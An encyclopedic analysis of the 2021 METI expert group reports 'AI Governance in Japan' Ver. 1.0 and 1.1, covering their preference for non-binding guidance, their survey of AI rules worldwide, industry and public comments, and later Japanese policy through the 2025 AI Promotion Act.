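# "AI Governance in Japan" Ver. 1.0 and 1.1: the 2021 expert group reports for Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry

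## What the two reports are and the ideas they start from

*AI Governance in Japan* is a report on how Japan should govern artificial intelligence (AI), which an expert group wrote for the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI). The interim version, METI's *AI Governance in Japan Ver. 1.0* (2021), is dated 15 January 2021, and the revised version, METI's *AI Governance in Japan Ver. 1.1* (2021), is dated 9 July 2021. Both reach the same main conclusions. The group judged legally binding requirements for AI across all sectors "unnecessary at the moment" and recommended non-binding guidance that would set goals and let companies choose how to meet them.

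The version numbers can be confusing because METI also used them for a separate document, *Governance Guidelines for Implementation of AI Principles*. Ver. 1.0 of the guidelines came out in 2021, on the same day as Ver. 1.1 of the report, and Ver. 1.1 of the guidelines followed in 2022.

### The commission and the two versions

The work began when the government asked ministries to work out what AI governance in Japan should look like, considering regulation, standards, guidelines and audits. It made this request in the follow-up to its AI Strategy 2019 and again in the Integrated Innovation Strategy 2020. The result was meant to make Japanese industry more competitive, make the public readier to accept AI, and put into practice the AI principles that Japan had already adopted. METI's slides on the interim report, *我が国のAIガバナンスの在り方 ver. 1.0* (2021), list the Council for Science, Technology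 and Innovation, the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, and METI for the task. The government repeated the request in its AI Strategy 2021 of 11 June, according to a summary by the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications.

Regulation was first in the list of instruments, so the group was free to recommend it. The two aims weigh slightly against regulation, because both concern the uptake of AI by companies and the public, and protection from harm is included only through the principles.

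METI had a group working by mid-2020. The law firm Nishimura & Asahi announced that June, in *Shinnosuke Fukuoka appointed as a Member* (2020), that one of its partners had joined. The firm translated the group's name as "AI Social Implementation Architecture Study Group", but METI calls it the Expert Group on Architecture for AI Principles to be Practiced in English. This group wrote the January report. The July report's title page names only its successor, the Expert Group on How AI Principles Should be Implemented, so readers can easily credit the successor with both versions.

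The group's task changed along with its name. METI explained the new task in a one-page statement of purpose for the successor group, *AI原則の実践の在り方に関する検討会の趣旨*. The first group had sorted the elements of AI governance into layers. The second was to take those layers as given, concentrate on the cross-sector rules that lie between general principles and detailed practice, and advise the people drafting the Governance Guidelines.

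Between the two versions, METI held a public consultation from 15 January to 13 February 2021, which drew 18 submissions from Japan and abroad. The software industry association BSA (2021) submitted comments on 12 February. On the same day, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce and the U.S.-Japan Business Council jointly submitted *Comments on METI's "Interim Report on AI Governance in Japan"* (2021). METI replied on 9 July in *「我が国のAIガバナンスの在り方 ver. 1.0（AI社会実装アーキテクチャー検討会 中間報告書）」の意見募集に寄せられた御意見について* (2021), a table that sorts the main comments under 14 headings, with an answer beside each. The comments included both support for voluntary guidance and a demand to make it binding, but the table doesn't name the commenters or show how many held each opinion.

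### Who sat on the group

Toshiya Watanabe, a professor at the University of Tokyo's Institute for Future Initiatives, chaired the group under both names. The member lists at the end of the two reports break down as follows.

| Affiliation | Ver. 1.0 report | Ver. 1.1 report |
|---|---|---|
| Universities | 5 | 5 |
| Law firms | 2 | 2 |
| Companies | 7 | 8 |
| National research institute | 0 | 2 |
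| Consumer organizations | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 14 | 19 |

Seven members of the first group, half the total, came from companies. Four of them worked for technology businesses (NTT DATA, Panasonic, Microsoft Japan and the AI developer PKSHA Technology), and the others included an insurer and an auditor. Most of the academics taught law.

One commenter told METI that the group on this list seemed to lack a consumer's point of view. The commenter wrote that consumers fear that profiling and unfairly low ratings will lead to discrimination. METI agreed that the viewpoint mattered and promised to add members who held it. The July list adds Yukiko Furuya, president of the Consumer Conference for Sustainability, and Etsuko Masuda, president of the Japan Association of Consumer Affairs Specialists. But in the English texts, the section on consumers is word for word the same in July as in January.

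Another commenter asked METI to include the opinions of minorities and of specialists in ending discrimination. METI answered that it had added members to make the group more diverse. Besides the two consumer representatives, the new members were two staff of the National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology (AIST), a Panasonic engineer who replaced a colleague, and Kaoru Chujo, who heads the company SoW Insight. Roy Sugimura, one of the two from AIST, leads the Japanese committee that mirrors the international standards body for AI, as Sugimura stated in *Response to NIST Request for Public Comment regarding NIST AI Risk Management*. None of the new members' affiliations is with an organization that represents a minority or works against discrimination, though affiliations alone cannot show what members know or which communities they belong to. The chapter on stakeholders'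 opinions is firmer evidence, since it still has the same three parts: industry, views heard in the group and on other occasions, and consumers. METI met the first commenter's request, at least in the membership, but there is no sign that it met this one.

### What the group meant by its terms

In a footnote to both versions, the group limited the term "AI" to weak AI, meaning software that performs particular tasks without human-like general intelligence. Within weak AI, it meant chiefly machine learning, in which programs derive their behaviour from data. The group said it chose this definition because weak AI was the kind that had reached practical use.

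The group defines AI governance as the design and operation of technological, organizational and social systems by stakeholders to keep the risks of using AI "at levels acceptable to stakeholders" and make the most of its positive impact. Under this definition, law is one instrument among several, alongside companies' internal procedures and technical safeguards. The definition sets no fixed standard of safety. A risk is low enough when stakeholders accept it, so much depends on who counts as a stakeholder, and the complaints about the group's membership concern the substance of the report as well as the process behind it.

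For the goals of governance the group turned to the Cabinet Office's *Social Principles of Human-Centric AI*, which the government adopted in March 2019. They start from three values (dignity, diversity and inclusion, and sustainability), and there are seven of them:

1. AI should be human-centric and respect fundamental rights.
2. People should have the education and literacy to deal with it.
3. Privacy.
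4. Security.
5. Fair competition, without undue concentration of wealth or power.
6. Fairness, accountability and transparency in decisions.
7. Innovation.

The Social Principles are addressed to society at large, above all to legislators and administrators, and anticipate a separate set of principles for developers and operators. METI's expert group inferred that a company need not cover all seven, and that fair competition and innovation were mainly the state's responsibility. *Social Principles of Human-Centric AI*, as reprinted by Digital Watch, refers to "highly complex information systems in general" rather than defining AI by any particular technology. Its goals thus cover far more than the machine learning for which the expert group was designing governance.

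"Hard law" means rules that courts or authorities can enforce. "Soft law" means guidelines, standards and similar rules that carry no legal penalty. Japan's preference for soft law predates METI's group. *The Development of AI Ethics in Japan* (2023), a history drawn from official documents and interviews with three committee members, traces it to earlier guidelines from the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. In a 2017 draft, that ministry's experts described their text as "non-regulatory and non-binding soft law". One of the drafters recalled that the computer scientists in the room thought humans would be unable to control future AI, while the legal scholars insisted that humans must control it. On this account, soft law was partly a way around that disagreement, because both groups could accept abstract, voluntary wording.

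The same history concludes that Japan's official AI ethics lacks mechanisms for practical implementation, perpetuates inequality and amounts to "ethics-washing", the use of ethical language to put off regulation. Its documents and three interviews are decent evidence of how officials framed the subject, but much weaker evidence of how the principles affected inequality. The criticism about implementation is harder to dismiss, because METI's group had to close that gap and the history covers the two years after the group reported.

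### Where goal-based governance comes from

The expert group took its central idea from *Governance Innovation: Redesigning Law and Architecture for Society 5.0*, which METI (2020) published in July 2020. A study group led by the economist Noriyuki Yanagawa produced the report. "Society 5.0" is the Japanese government's name for a future in which digital systems and the physical world are integrated. Katsuya Uenoyama of PKSHA Technology was a member of both groups.

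Its argument starts with the usual way of regulating business, in which the legislature prescribes conduct in detail, inspectors check compliance at intervals, and authorities or courts punish breaches. The study group called this rule-based regulation and counted more than 240 Japanese laws that regulate particular trades or activities this way. It thought the method had worked well while technology changed slowly, humans made the decisions, and business stayed within national borders.

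Digital technology upset those conditions. A law that prescribes a technique becomes outdated when the technique does, and Japan is slow to revise its laws. Yanagawa suggested this was possibly because lawmakers are so anxious to avoid mistakes. Inspectors used to check whether software followed the rules its designers had written, but this is harder with machine learning because a system's parameters change with the data it receives. Companies also now hold the knowledge needed to write good rules, and the government can't see it. The study group therefore wanted companies, together with users and communities, to help make the rules, monitor compliance and enforce them. It also wanted goal-based regulation, in which the law names the value to protect, such as safety or privacy, and leaves the technique open.

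Plant safety, one of the study group's examples, shows the difference between a rule and a goal. A rule would require operators to shut the plant down once a year and inspect it, which is roughly what the High Pressure Gas Safety Act requires of ordinary operators. A goal would require them to keep the plant safe by any method that demonstrably works, so they could rely on sensors that monitor the equipment all year. Japan has partly adopted the goal-based approach. Operators with such technology and sound risk management can qualify to run for up to eight years without a shutdown, though they must still carry out inspections.

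A regulator that no longer prescribes the method needs another way to learn whether the method is good. The study group therefore proposed "comply and explain". The phrase adapts "comply or explain", a corporate governance approach that lets a company either follow a principle or give its reasons for departing from it. Under "comply and explain", every company must reach the goal and show how it did so. Depending on the risk, the company might support its explanation with a self-check, a review by peers or a third party, or an external audit.

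The study group acknowledged that a law setting only a goal gives officials wide discretion and leaves companies unsure what it forbids. It also acknowledged that firms without expertise struggle to account for their actions, and that some firms will do too much and others too little. It therefore proposed non-binding guidelines, written with many stakeholders, to connect the goal with daily practice. The expert group's main recommendation comes directly from that proposal.

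Two of the premises are weaker than the reports' confident tone suggests. One is that companies hold the information. Yanagawa pointed out in the preface that this is nothing new, and that international banking regulation has long operated on the same assumption. So a government that knows less than the firms it supervises can still bind them. With AI, though, the firms may not know either, since the study group conceded that businesses often cannot predict how their systems will behave. The Japan Deep Learning Association's *Study Group 'AI governance and its Evaluation' Report on the Session #9* (2021) records a February 2021 discussion with METI officials. According to that record, AI vendors had failed to get across to their clients why risk assessment was necessary, and the clients were not asking for it.

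The other premise is that goals change less than technology does. In 2020 the study group expected the ultimate objectives of law to change little, which made them suitable to write into a statute. Seven months later, at the same JDLA meeting, the METI official Hiroki Habuka presented a draft sequel in which the goals "constantly change" along with society and need regular review. The finished version, METI (2021), appeared on 30 July, three weeks after the Ver. 1.1 report. If goals change too, a goal-based rule still lasts longer than a technical one, but it needs continual revision.

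The expert group's version of the idea also gives the goals less legal force. In the 2020 study, the law sets the goals and only the guidelines under them are voluntary. The study group wanted "adequately effective penalties and liabilities" for companies that broke the law. The expert group took its goals from the Social Principles, which are not a statute. Existing laws on privacy, product liability and particular industries still applied to AI, but no law required companies to follow the principles themselves. A company that ignored the voluntary guidance would still have had to meet the goals under the 2020 model, but under the expert group's version it would have to do so only where some other law required it.

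## The survey of AI rules in Japan and abroad

Before making recommendations, the expert group collected the AI rules that governments, standards bodies and other organizations had adopted or proposed, and sorted them by function. The survey fills 16 of the 33 pages of METI's Ver. 1.1 report.

### Four layers of rules

The group took its framework from the *Governance Innovation* study and adapted it to AI. It has four layers.

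| Layer | What belongs in it | An example from the survey |
|---|---|---|
| Goals | Values to protect, whatever the technology | The AI principles of the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, agreed in May 2019 |
| Horizontal intermediate rules | Guidelines, binding regulation and international standards that apply across sectors | Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework |
| Rules for specific targets | Rules for one use, one sector or the government itself | Illinois's law on AI in video job interviews |
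| Monitoring and enforcement | Ways to check compliance and respond to failures | Canada's requirement to report how well the government's automated decision systems work |

The first layer covers the goals of governance, and the other three cover how to achieve them. The group thought countries had discussed how to achieve these goals mainly within their own legal systems, and it wanted a structure that any country could use. The structure works well for classifying rules, but it doesn't help anyone decide whether a country needs a rule in a given layer. Some rules fit more than one layer. The group placed Canada's directive in the third layer because it governs the state's own use of AI, although its reporting requirement is a form of monitoring.

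Facial recognition comes under all four layers. Privacy is one of the goals in the first. In the second, the European Commission's 2021 proposal for an AI regulation classed remote biometric identification, which recognizes people at a distance by their faces or other physical features, as high-risk. In the third, San Francisco banned the police from using facial recognition and Washington State passed its own limits. The European proposal also extends to the fourth, because it would require a check that high-risk systems conform to the rules before they go into use.

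The group concluded that mandatory rules, where a country needs them, should apply to particular uses of AI rather than to the technology itself. For example, people who unlock a phone with their face generally know that AI is involved and can choose another method, but people who walk past a street camera usually can't.

The two English texts differ on street cameras. METI's Ver. 1.0 report suggested that "restrictions" might be necessary to protect privacy, even for cameras meant to prevent crime. In July, the Ver. 1.1 report instead suggested "operational guidelines, etc." that would protect privacy without limiting the technology's benefits. It gives no reason for the softer wording.

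### Agreement about risk, disagreement about its levels

Under a risk-based approach, the strictness of a rule depends on how much harm the AI could do. The group called this approach international common ground, citing the European Commission, US federal guidance of November 2020, and business groups in Europe, the United States and Japan. According to METI's summary in its replies to comments on the Ver. 1.0 report, the electronics industry association JEITA also supported the approach.

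Agreement on a risk-based approach is fairly limited. The European Commission used the idea to justify binding duties for dangerous applications, while the US guidance used it to argue for restraint, on the ground that agencies need not mitigate every foreseeable risk. The expert group wrote that the European consumer organization BEUC did not seem to disagree with a risk-based approach, but BEUC had asked the Commission to revise and broaden its version.

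The European Commission's White Paper on AI of February 2020 proposed binding requirements for high-risk AI only. Four law specialists, Schneider, Clément and colleagues, explained the test for high risk that June in *Response to the public consultation on the White Paper*. An application would normally count as high-risk only if it belonged to a listed sector, such as healthcare, transport or energy, and was also risky enough in itself. They thought sector was the wrong test for private companies. Two of their examples of high-risk AI, recruitment and credit scoring, fall outside those three sectors.

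Others disliked the split for opposite reasons. BEUC thought it would leave too much AI unregulated. *INNOVATIVE AND TRUSTWORTHY AI*, an October 2020 position paper by Denmark and 13 other EU member states, said that judging by sector and application alone would put too much AI in the high-risk class.

Germany's Data Ethics Commission (2019), which the federal government had appointed for one year, proposed five levels instead:

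1. Negligible potential for harm: no special measures.
2. Some potential for harm: duties such as publishing a risk assessment, or checks by a supervisor after release.
3. Regular or significant potential for harm: possibly a licence before use as well.
4. Serious potential for harm: closer oversight, which could include a live connection that lets the supervisor watch the system constantly.
5. Untenable potential for harm: a complete or partial ban.

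A system's level depends on how likely harm is and how severe it would be. For severity, Germany's Data Ethics Commission considered the rights at stake, the number of people affected, and damage to society beyond the sum of individual harms. METI's group summarized the five levels correctly but left out that the commission wanted them in a new EU regulation, the kind of law METI's group judged unnecessary. That regulation would set "general horizontal requirements", which rules for each sector would then fill in.

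The group also described a division of risks by type of harm. Physical risks are death, injury and property damage. Social risks include discrimination, manipulation and total surveillance. The division comes from a response by Schneider and colleagues. The group credited it to the European Law Institute and the universities of Vienna and Freiburg, though the response states that it isn't the official view of the institute or any other body.

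The argument for separating physical and social risks is that physical risks predate AI. A crash has the same effect on the victim whether the AI or the brakes failed, so lawmakers should update existing law on product safety and liability. Social risks are more specific to AI because an unjust decision can be hidden in code that looks neutral and that other developers then copy. The response recommended a list of banned practices for social risks and, for high-risk uses only, a full set of binding duties. The response acknowledged that the two types of risk overlap. Software that helps a doctor decide on treatment can injure a patient and also change how doctor and patient deal with each other.

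The UK's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation used a more concrete method, rating particular risks, such as biased decisions and cyberattacks, as higher, medium or low in five sectors. METI's group adopted none of these schemes and left risk assessment to the guidance it called for.

### Guidelines and standards

The group divided non-binding guidelines into two kinds, one of which contains commentary on each principle in turn. For example, the EU's Assessment List for Trustworthy AI, which a European expert group completed in July 2020, has questions for companies under seven requirements, such as human oversight and transparency. The AI guidelines of Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications are also organized by principle.

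Other guidelines build the principles into the way a company works. Singapore's Model Framework starts with two principles, that AI decisions should be explainable, transparent and fair, and that AI should be human-centric. The rest of the framework follows the tasks of a company's managers, who assign responsibility within the firm, decide how far humans should be involved in a decision, manage operations, and communicate with the people affected. It discusses fairness as part of these tasks. The UK's guidance on explaining AI decisions has separate parts for compliance staff, engineers and senior managers.

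METI's slides on the interim report recommend guidance that fits easily into corporate governance, which is closer to Singapore's framework than to the EU's list. Companies had told the group that they struggled to turn principles into internal rules. The group had no evidence that firms using Singapore's framework behaved better than firms using the EU's list, and little evidence existed because the list was only six months old in January 2021.

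International standards belong to the same layer. Much of the work takes place in ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, a subcommittee that the two main international standards bodies set up in October 2017. Japan chaired two of its six working groups. Japan was basing its proposals on how to evaluate AI on a guideline to machine learning quality, which AIST, the national research institute, published in June 2020. The Japanese committee also worked with CEN and CENELEC, the EU's standards bodies, and held a joint workshop with them in September 2020.

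Standards are voluntary, but a binding law can rely on them. The group noted that the EU proposal provided for harmonized standards on remote biometric identification. Japan's work on standards could therefore influence what European law requires of Japanese exporters, even if Japan passed no such law.

### Binding rules across sectors

The group found that no government had adopted a binding AI regulation that applied across sectors, and this was still true in July 2021. The European Commission was considering one, and in July 2020 it had published options ranging from soft law and voluntary labels to mandatory requirements for all AI.

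The group cited the position paper by Denmark and 13 other EU member states as a sign that Europe was divided. It summarized the paper as a call to turn to soft law, but this is only part of what the paper recommends. The 14 countries wanted self-regulation and voluntary labels "as a supplement to existing legislation", and a "risk-based legislative framework" where existing law failed to deal with a risk. The Danish Government, which led the initiative, accepted a new EU framework for serious risks such as discriminatory decisions and irreversible injuries.

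Like METI's group, Justicia's *EU nations call for ‘soft law solutions’ in future Artificial Intelligence regulation* (2020) stressed the soft-law half of the 14 countries' position. It also noted a possible conflict with Germany, which had not signed. The paper is good evidence that European governments disagreed about how much AI to regulate, but not that these 14 opposed binding rules. METI's group also left out the German proposal for a regulation, so readers of its survey would underestimate the support for binding law in Europe. But the group did report that Schneider and colleagues wanted new legislation on social risks, so its omissions were not systematic.

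On 21 April 2021 the European Commission proposed the regulation that later became the EU AI Act. The Ver. 1.1 report describes four categories:

- AI with unacceptable risk.
- High-risk AI, which must meet mandatory requirements.
- AI that is subject to transparency duties.
- AI with minimal or no risk, for which the proposal only encourages voluntary measures.

The proposal replaced the two-way split with something closer to the German levels. The German expert network Plattform Lernende Systeme found that the proposal relied on the same idea of "criticality", a measure of the danger a system poses in a particular context.

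The group compared three articles of the proposal with voluntary standards and guidelines. Article 9 would require a risk management system for high-risk AI, and the group pointed to ISO/IEC AWI 42001, a standard for managing AI. Article 10 would require relevant and representative data, and the group connected this to three items in AIST's guideline: sufficient analysis of the problem, coverage of the different cases, and coverage in the test data. Article 15 would require robustness. The group thought companies could achieve this with technical backups such as fail-safes, so it considered the article "mostly compatible" with Japanese quality assurance guidelines from May 2019.

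The match for Article 9 is the weakest. "AWI" means "approved work item", a standard that a committee has agreed to write but has not finished, so companies could not yet have been following it. The group also offered no match for record-keeping, information for users or human oversight, all of which the White Paper had listed as possible requirements. It acknowledged that the Japanese practices, unlike the EU's proposed requirements, were optional. The comparison makes it plausible that a careful Japanese company was already doing part of what the EU would demand, but it does not show how many companies were that careful.

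### Rules for uses, sectors and government

Rules for particular uses mostly concerned surveillance and hiring. Illinois requires employers to notify applicants and get their consent before using AI to analyze recorded video interviews. A bill in New York City would have regulated the sale of software that filters job candidates. A 2019 bill in the US Congress would have let the Federal Trade Commission require companies to assess their systems for bias.

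All the examples under this heading are American or European. The closest Japanese measures, mentioned in a footnote to the recommendations, are amendments to the Act on the Protection of Personal Information. In response to concerns about profiling, legislators prohibited improper use of personal data and made it easier for people to have their data deleted.

Japan had done more in individual sectors. It revised the Road Traffic Act and the Road Transport Vehicle Act to allow cars with level 3 automation, which drive themselves under set conditions while a human stays ready to take over. It kept the rule in Article 17 of the Medical Practitioners' Act that only doctors may practise medicine, and the health ministry confirmed in December 2018 that the doctor remains responsible for the final judgment when AI assists.

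Both examples mainly concern physical risks, for which Schneider and colleagues also thought updated sector law was enough. The examples are much weaker support for relying on sector law to address discrimination or manipulation.

The survey's most demanding rule on government use of AI is Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, in effect since April 2020. Federal bodies must assess an algorithm's impact, be open about its use, check its quality, give people a way to object, and report on its effectiveness. The UK had guidance on data ethics, AI projects and procurement. Japan had a discussion paper by advisers to the government's chief information officer. One of these advisers, Kenzaburo Tamaru of Microsoft Japan, also sat on METI's group.

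Both versions state that Japan had made little progress in this area and that the government might need guidance as a user of AI. The February 2025 interim report of a government study group, the AI戦略会議・AI制度研究会, still listed proper procurement and use of AI by the state among its policy directions.

### Monitoring and enforcement

The group found proposals for this layer but listed no AI rules in force at this layer. The European Commission proposed requiring suppliers of high-risk AI to keep documents for the authorities, monitor their products after sale and report serious incidents, with penalties for breaches. The *Governance Innovation* study group preferred "comply and explain", with feedback to help companies improve.

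Although the study group wanted effective penalties, it argued that punishing a company that had done its best would not prevent further harm and might discourage research. It suggested a committee to investigate accidents. The committee could use deferred prosecution to get companies to hand over information.

Neither approach had a record to examine. Throughout, the survey compares legal texts and stated positions, and it contains no findings on whether San Francisco's ban changed policing or whether Illinois's consent rule protected applicants. Many of the rules were too new for such findings. Canada's directive, for example, had been in effect for only nine months when the Ver. 1.0 report came out.

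The survey's coverage is wide but uneven. The Ver. 1.1 report includes Dubai's procurement toolkit and a New Zealand study of predictive models, but discusses no rule from China. In February 2021, JEITA told METI that it agreed with the direction of the interim report but hoped the next stage would be at least as concrete as the European White Paper.

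## Why the group judged binding rules across all sectors unnecessary

The survey found no binding AI law that applied across sectors. In a single sentence that is the same in both versions, the group called "legally-binding horizontal requirements for AI systems" unnecessary "at the moment". It cited the opinion of industry and the effort to improve public literacy through a government handbook on AI.

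### Limits of the conclusion

The group left room for regulation. In the closing remarks of METI's Ver. 1.0 report, it wrote that soft law should be the main instrument "at least at this moment", except in some specific areas. It added that Japan should keep discussing the matter because concrete debate had only just begun worldwide.

For cars and healthcare, the group wanted the bodies responsible for each industry's laws to take the lead, rather than officials who approach AI from an information technology perspective. It reasoned that a sector's long-established concept of safety may still apply when AI is introduced.

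The group also advised that any later debate about binding rules across all sectors should weigh AI's potential benefits along with its risks, and consider that technical progress might remove some of those risks. It said any mandatory rule should cover particular uses rather than a technology itself, as the survey had concluded, and that the rule's scope should depend on factors such as the system's purpose and scale.

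These terms favour restraint in regulating, because the group reminded future lawmakers that technology might eliminate risks but did not add in the same passage that it might create new ones.

### The evidence from industry

Most of the evidence on industry's views came from Europe. In July 2020 the European Commission published an inception impact assessment, a short document that sets out policy options before the Commission drafts a law. METI's group read the comments that companies and industry associations sent in reply and summarized them as follows.

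| The Commission's option | Reaction of companies and industry groups |
|---|---|
| 1. Soft law | General agreement. Many wanted it to support self-regulation or guidance for each sector. |
| 2. Voluntary labelling | Little support. Critics called it premature, burdensome or of no added value. |
| 3a. Mandatory rules for remote biometric identification | Generally favourable, if the rules were clear and not too prescriptive. |
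| 3b. Mandatory rules for high-risk AI | Many agreed in theory but wanted a carefully defined scope. |
| 3c. Mandatory rules for all AI | No favourable comments. |
| 4. A combination | Some support, because risks differ between applications. |

The table supports a narrower conclusion than the group drew. Companies opposed duties on all AI, but many accepted duties on high-risk AI in principle. A law on high-risk AI is still horizontal if it covers many sectors, and the group listed the Commission's April 2021 proposal under binding horizontal regulation.

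Some commenters wanted to limit the rules to AI that substantially replaces human decisions, and one company wanted regulators to consider the opportunities lost by not using AI. A company could agree with rules for high-risk AI in theory and still oppose any that covered its own products. After the April 2021 proposal, the European industry groups Orgalim and DigitalEurope praised its risk-based approach but seemed to disagree with its choice of high-risk fields. METI's group saw no significant change in industry's position.

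The comments gave better support for exempting some sectors from new rules. The European Automobile Manufacturers' Association pointed out that cars already need approval before sale and that international talks on AI in vehicles had begun at a United Nations forum. MedTech Europe argued that the existing rules on medical devices already covered devices that contain AI. These are good reasons not to regulate the same product twice, but they don't apply to software that ranks job applicants, which has no comparable approval system.

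Companies were also worried about trade secrets. The Commission's White Paper had suggested that firms keep records and data and show them to the authorities on request. The business federation Keidanren and JEITA objected to handing over algorithms, and METI's group preferred to encourage voluntary explanations. But both associations also asked that any required disclosure be minimal and clearly justified, and a binding law could set those limits.

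The comments are also weak evidence because the group described support as "many", "some" or "not many" and gave no counts. Companies know what a rule would cost them, but they are not the best judges of whether other people need protection from their products. Their opinions could show that a horizontal law would be expensive or clumsy, but the group needed evidence about harm, and about how well existing law dealt with it, to show that such a law was unnecessary.

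### Public literacy

The Consumer Affairs Agency published its *Handbook on Use of AI* in July 2020 to help consumers use AI sensibly. Two surveys gave the group reason to think that consumers needed help. In a 2017 survey by Fujitsu Research Institute, respondents most often said they had no specific image of robots and AI yet. In a survey by BEUC, 21% of respondents had not heard of AI or did not understand its uses, and 43% felt that consumers received too little information.

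The group did not believe the handbook would be enough. In the section on consumers, it wrote that better literacy alone could not resolve the issues, because that approach assumes companies give consumers appropriate information. It therefore wanted an intermediate guideline to encourage companies to do so. Yet a few pages later it cited the handbook as one of its two reasons against binding rules that apply across all sectors, without repeating the reservation.

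The argument therefore depends on companies following voluntary guidance. Consumers may learn enough to make sensible choices if companies do so, but not from the handbook alone. Even a well-informed person can do little about a system they cannot see or refuse, such as a street camera or an employer's software that automatically rejects applicants. The handbook was also only six months old when the interim report came out, and the group offered no evidence that it had changed anyone's behaviour.

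### METI's later explanation

In January 2022, six months after the final report, METI gave a different reason. It was replying to a commenter who had asked, in a consultation on the Governance Guidelines opened in July 2021, what companies would gain by following the guidelines or lose by ignoring them. METI answered that AI was still developing and that its risks varied with use and design. For that reason, it said, the 2021 report had found binding cross-sector rules "not appropriate" at present.

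Both ideas are in the 2021 report, but the group did not give them as its reasons for this conclusion. METI quoted the group's reasons correctly in its next reply, to a commenter who thought non-binding guidelines would have little effect. The commenter wanted METI to state that parts of the guidelines might become binding later, and METI replied that neither document ruled out regulation by sector.

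The later explanation is stronger because it doesn't rely on the preferences of the companies concerned. "Not appropriate" also differs from "unnecessary", because a country may need protection from a risk and still lack a good general law for it.

The two facts METI cited do not rule out every horizontal law. They are a good argument against uniform, detailed duties for all AI, but almost nobody wanted those. If risks vary by use, a law can impose different duties on different uses, as the European proposal did. If technology changes quickly, a law can set goals and leave the methods open, which was METI's own idea in *Governance Innovation*.

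### For and against regulation in the public comments

The three industry submissions of 12 February 2021 all supported the group. JEITA agreed that Japan should do without binding cross-sector rules because AI suppliers were already making progress voluntarily. It also opposed new cross-sector laws on the data used in AI, preferring existing law with non-binding guidance for issues specific to AI.

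BSA agreed that horizontal requirements were unnecessary "at this stage". It argued that because risk depends on use, any new regulation should focus on applications that pose high risks to the public. It wanted each duty to fall on the company in the supply chain best able to reduce the risk. METI gave a similar reason a year later, but besides opposing a bad law, BSA used this reasoning to describe what a good one would look like.

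The U.S. Chamber of Commerce and the U.S.-Japan Business Council opposed binding "one-size-fits-all solutions" and noted that existing laws already cover many decisions made with AI. They wanted AI governance to address concrete harm to individuals that is empirically linked to AI. That standard would guard against rules based on speculation, but it would tend to delay rules until people had been harmed. It is also poorly suited to harm spread across society.

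The critics appear only in METI's summary of the comments. One comment was that METI should drop the guidelines' non-binding status and make them effective. Another was that companies could not achieve the AI principles without concrete measures and some limits on their conduct, and should accept the resulting burden. This second comment directly challenges the group's reasoning, because if respecting the principles necessarily costs money, companies' dislike of the cost is a poor reason not to impose duties.

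METI did not address that argument. It said that the interim report had already mentioned the problem of effectiveness and that the successor group would look for ways to improve effectiveness after the guidelines came out. It said it took the comments in favour of voluntary guidance as expressions of support.

The summary may also make support look broader than it was. Sentences that match JEITA's letter, some almost word for word, appear under at least seven of the summary's 14 headings, so each supportive entry cannot be counted as a separate supporter.

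### How "restrictions" on street cameras became "guidelines"

JEITA's letter also explains why the July report softened its wording on street cameras. JEITA's committee on personal data protection asked METI to replace the January report's sentence about restrictions with one saying that Japan needed to consider operational guidelines that would take account of privacy without obstructing the social benefits of innovative technology. JEITA accepted that some rules were necessary, but objected to starting from restrictions if careful operation could avoid the problem.

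METI's summary repeats JEITA's proposed sentence almost exactly, under the heading of personal information and privacy. The July report has the same content in English. JEITA was therefore probably the source of the new wording, though another commenter could have sent METI the same text.

In its published reply, METI wrote that it understood the comment as a proposal for guidelines in particular fields, in addition to the cross-sector guidelines, and would consider it as a future task. But JEITA had asked for guidelines in place of restrictions, and the report METI published the same day had already adopted that request, though the reply doesn't mention the change.

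In its recommendations on horizontal regulation, the group had given camera surveillance as its only example of a use that might need restriction. European industry had been fairly favourable to binding rules for remote biometric identification, and recognizing people through street cameras is a typical case of it. The final report took a softer position on regulating camera surveillance than the industry opinion it cited.

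### Binding law in Europe and Japan's turn away from it

Habuka's *Japan's Agile AI Governance in Action* (2025) compares Japan's approach with the EU's AI Act, a binding law adopted in May 2024 that applies across sectors. The Act treats systems that evaluate people, for example in hiring or credit scoring, as high-risk. Their providers must manage risks, keep technical documentation and control quality, and the Act also requires human oversight. A provider that neglects these procedures can break the law even if nobody is harmed. Japanese guidance recommends largely the same procedures, but a Japanese company normally faces legal action only if the outcome violates some other law.

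Japan came close to adopting part of Europe's approach to regulating AI. Habuka's *New Government Policy Shows Japan Favors a Light Touch for AI Regulation* (2025) describes two documents from the first half of 2024, one by the ruling Liberal Democratic Party and one by the Cabinet Office's AI strategy team. Both recommended new regulation of large foundation models, the general-purpose systems on which developers build many applications.

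The Cabinet Office's AI Policy Study Group abandoned that plan in its interim report of 4 February 2025. It preferred to rely on existing sector laws and voluntary measures by business. It proposed a new law, without legal sanctions, mainly to set up a central body for AI policy and let the government collect information. It also rejected regulating models by size and wanted any future rules to be based on actual risk. This was close to METI's 2021 position.

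Habuka attributes the reversal partly to the complexity of AI risks and the difficulty of assessing advanced models. Habuka's other causes are political, namely the relaxation of regulation under President Trump and the Liberal Democratic Party's loss of its majority in October 2024, which made ambitious legislation hard to pass. The political causes explain why Japan did not regulate, but they do not show that regulation was unnecessary. Habuka worked in 2021 in the METI division that handled the consultation on the interim report, and so is not a detached observer of this policy.

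Public interest had grown since 2021, when METI received 18 submissions. According to the Cabinet Office's *「中間とりまとめ（案）」に対する意見募集結果* (2025), 1,868 individuals and 38 organizations commented on the draft of the 2025 interim report.

### The AI Promotion Act of 2025

The Diet, Japan's parliament, passed the Act on Promotion of Research, Development, and Utilization of AI-Related Technology on 28 May 2025, and it was fully in force by 1 September. According to the Cabinet Office's *人工知能戦略専門調査会における検討状況について* (2025), the government justified the Act on the grounds that Japan lagged in developing and using AI and that many people were anxious about AI. The Cabinet Office concluded that Japan needed a new law in addition to criminal law and the laws for each industry.

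The Act assigns most tasks to the state. A headquarters led by the prime minister prepares a national AI plan, and the government issues guidelines, studies cases where AI has infringed people's rights, and gives companies guidance and advice. Businesses "must cooperate" with government measures, but the Act has no penalty for refusing. Habuka therefore describes their responsibilities as legally non-binding.

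According to Chambers' *AI Regulation in Japan*, the government approved its guidelines on 19 December 2025 and the first AI Basic Plan four days later. It can publish the name of an offending company if it thinks this necessary. Publicity could hurt a company that depends on its reputation in Japan, but it is a much weaker threat than a fine.

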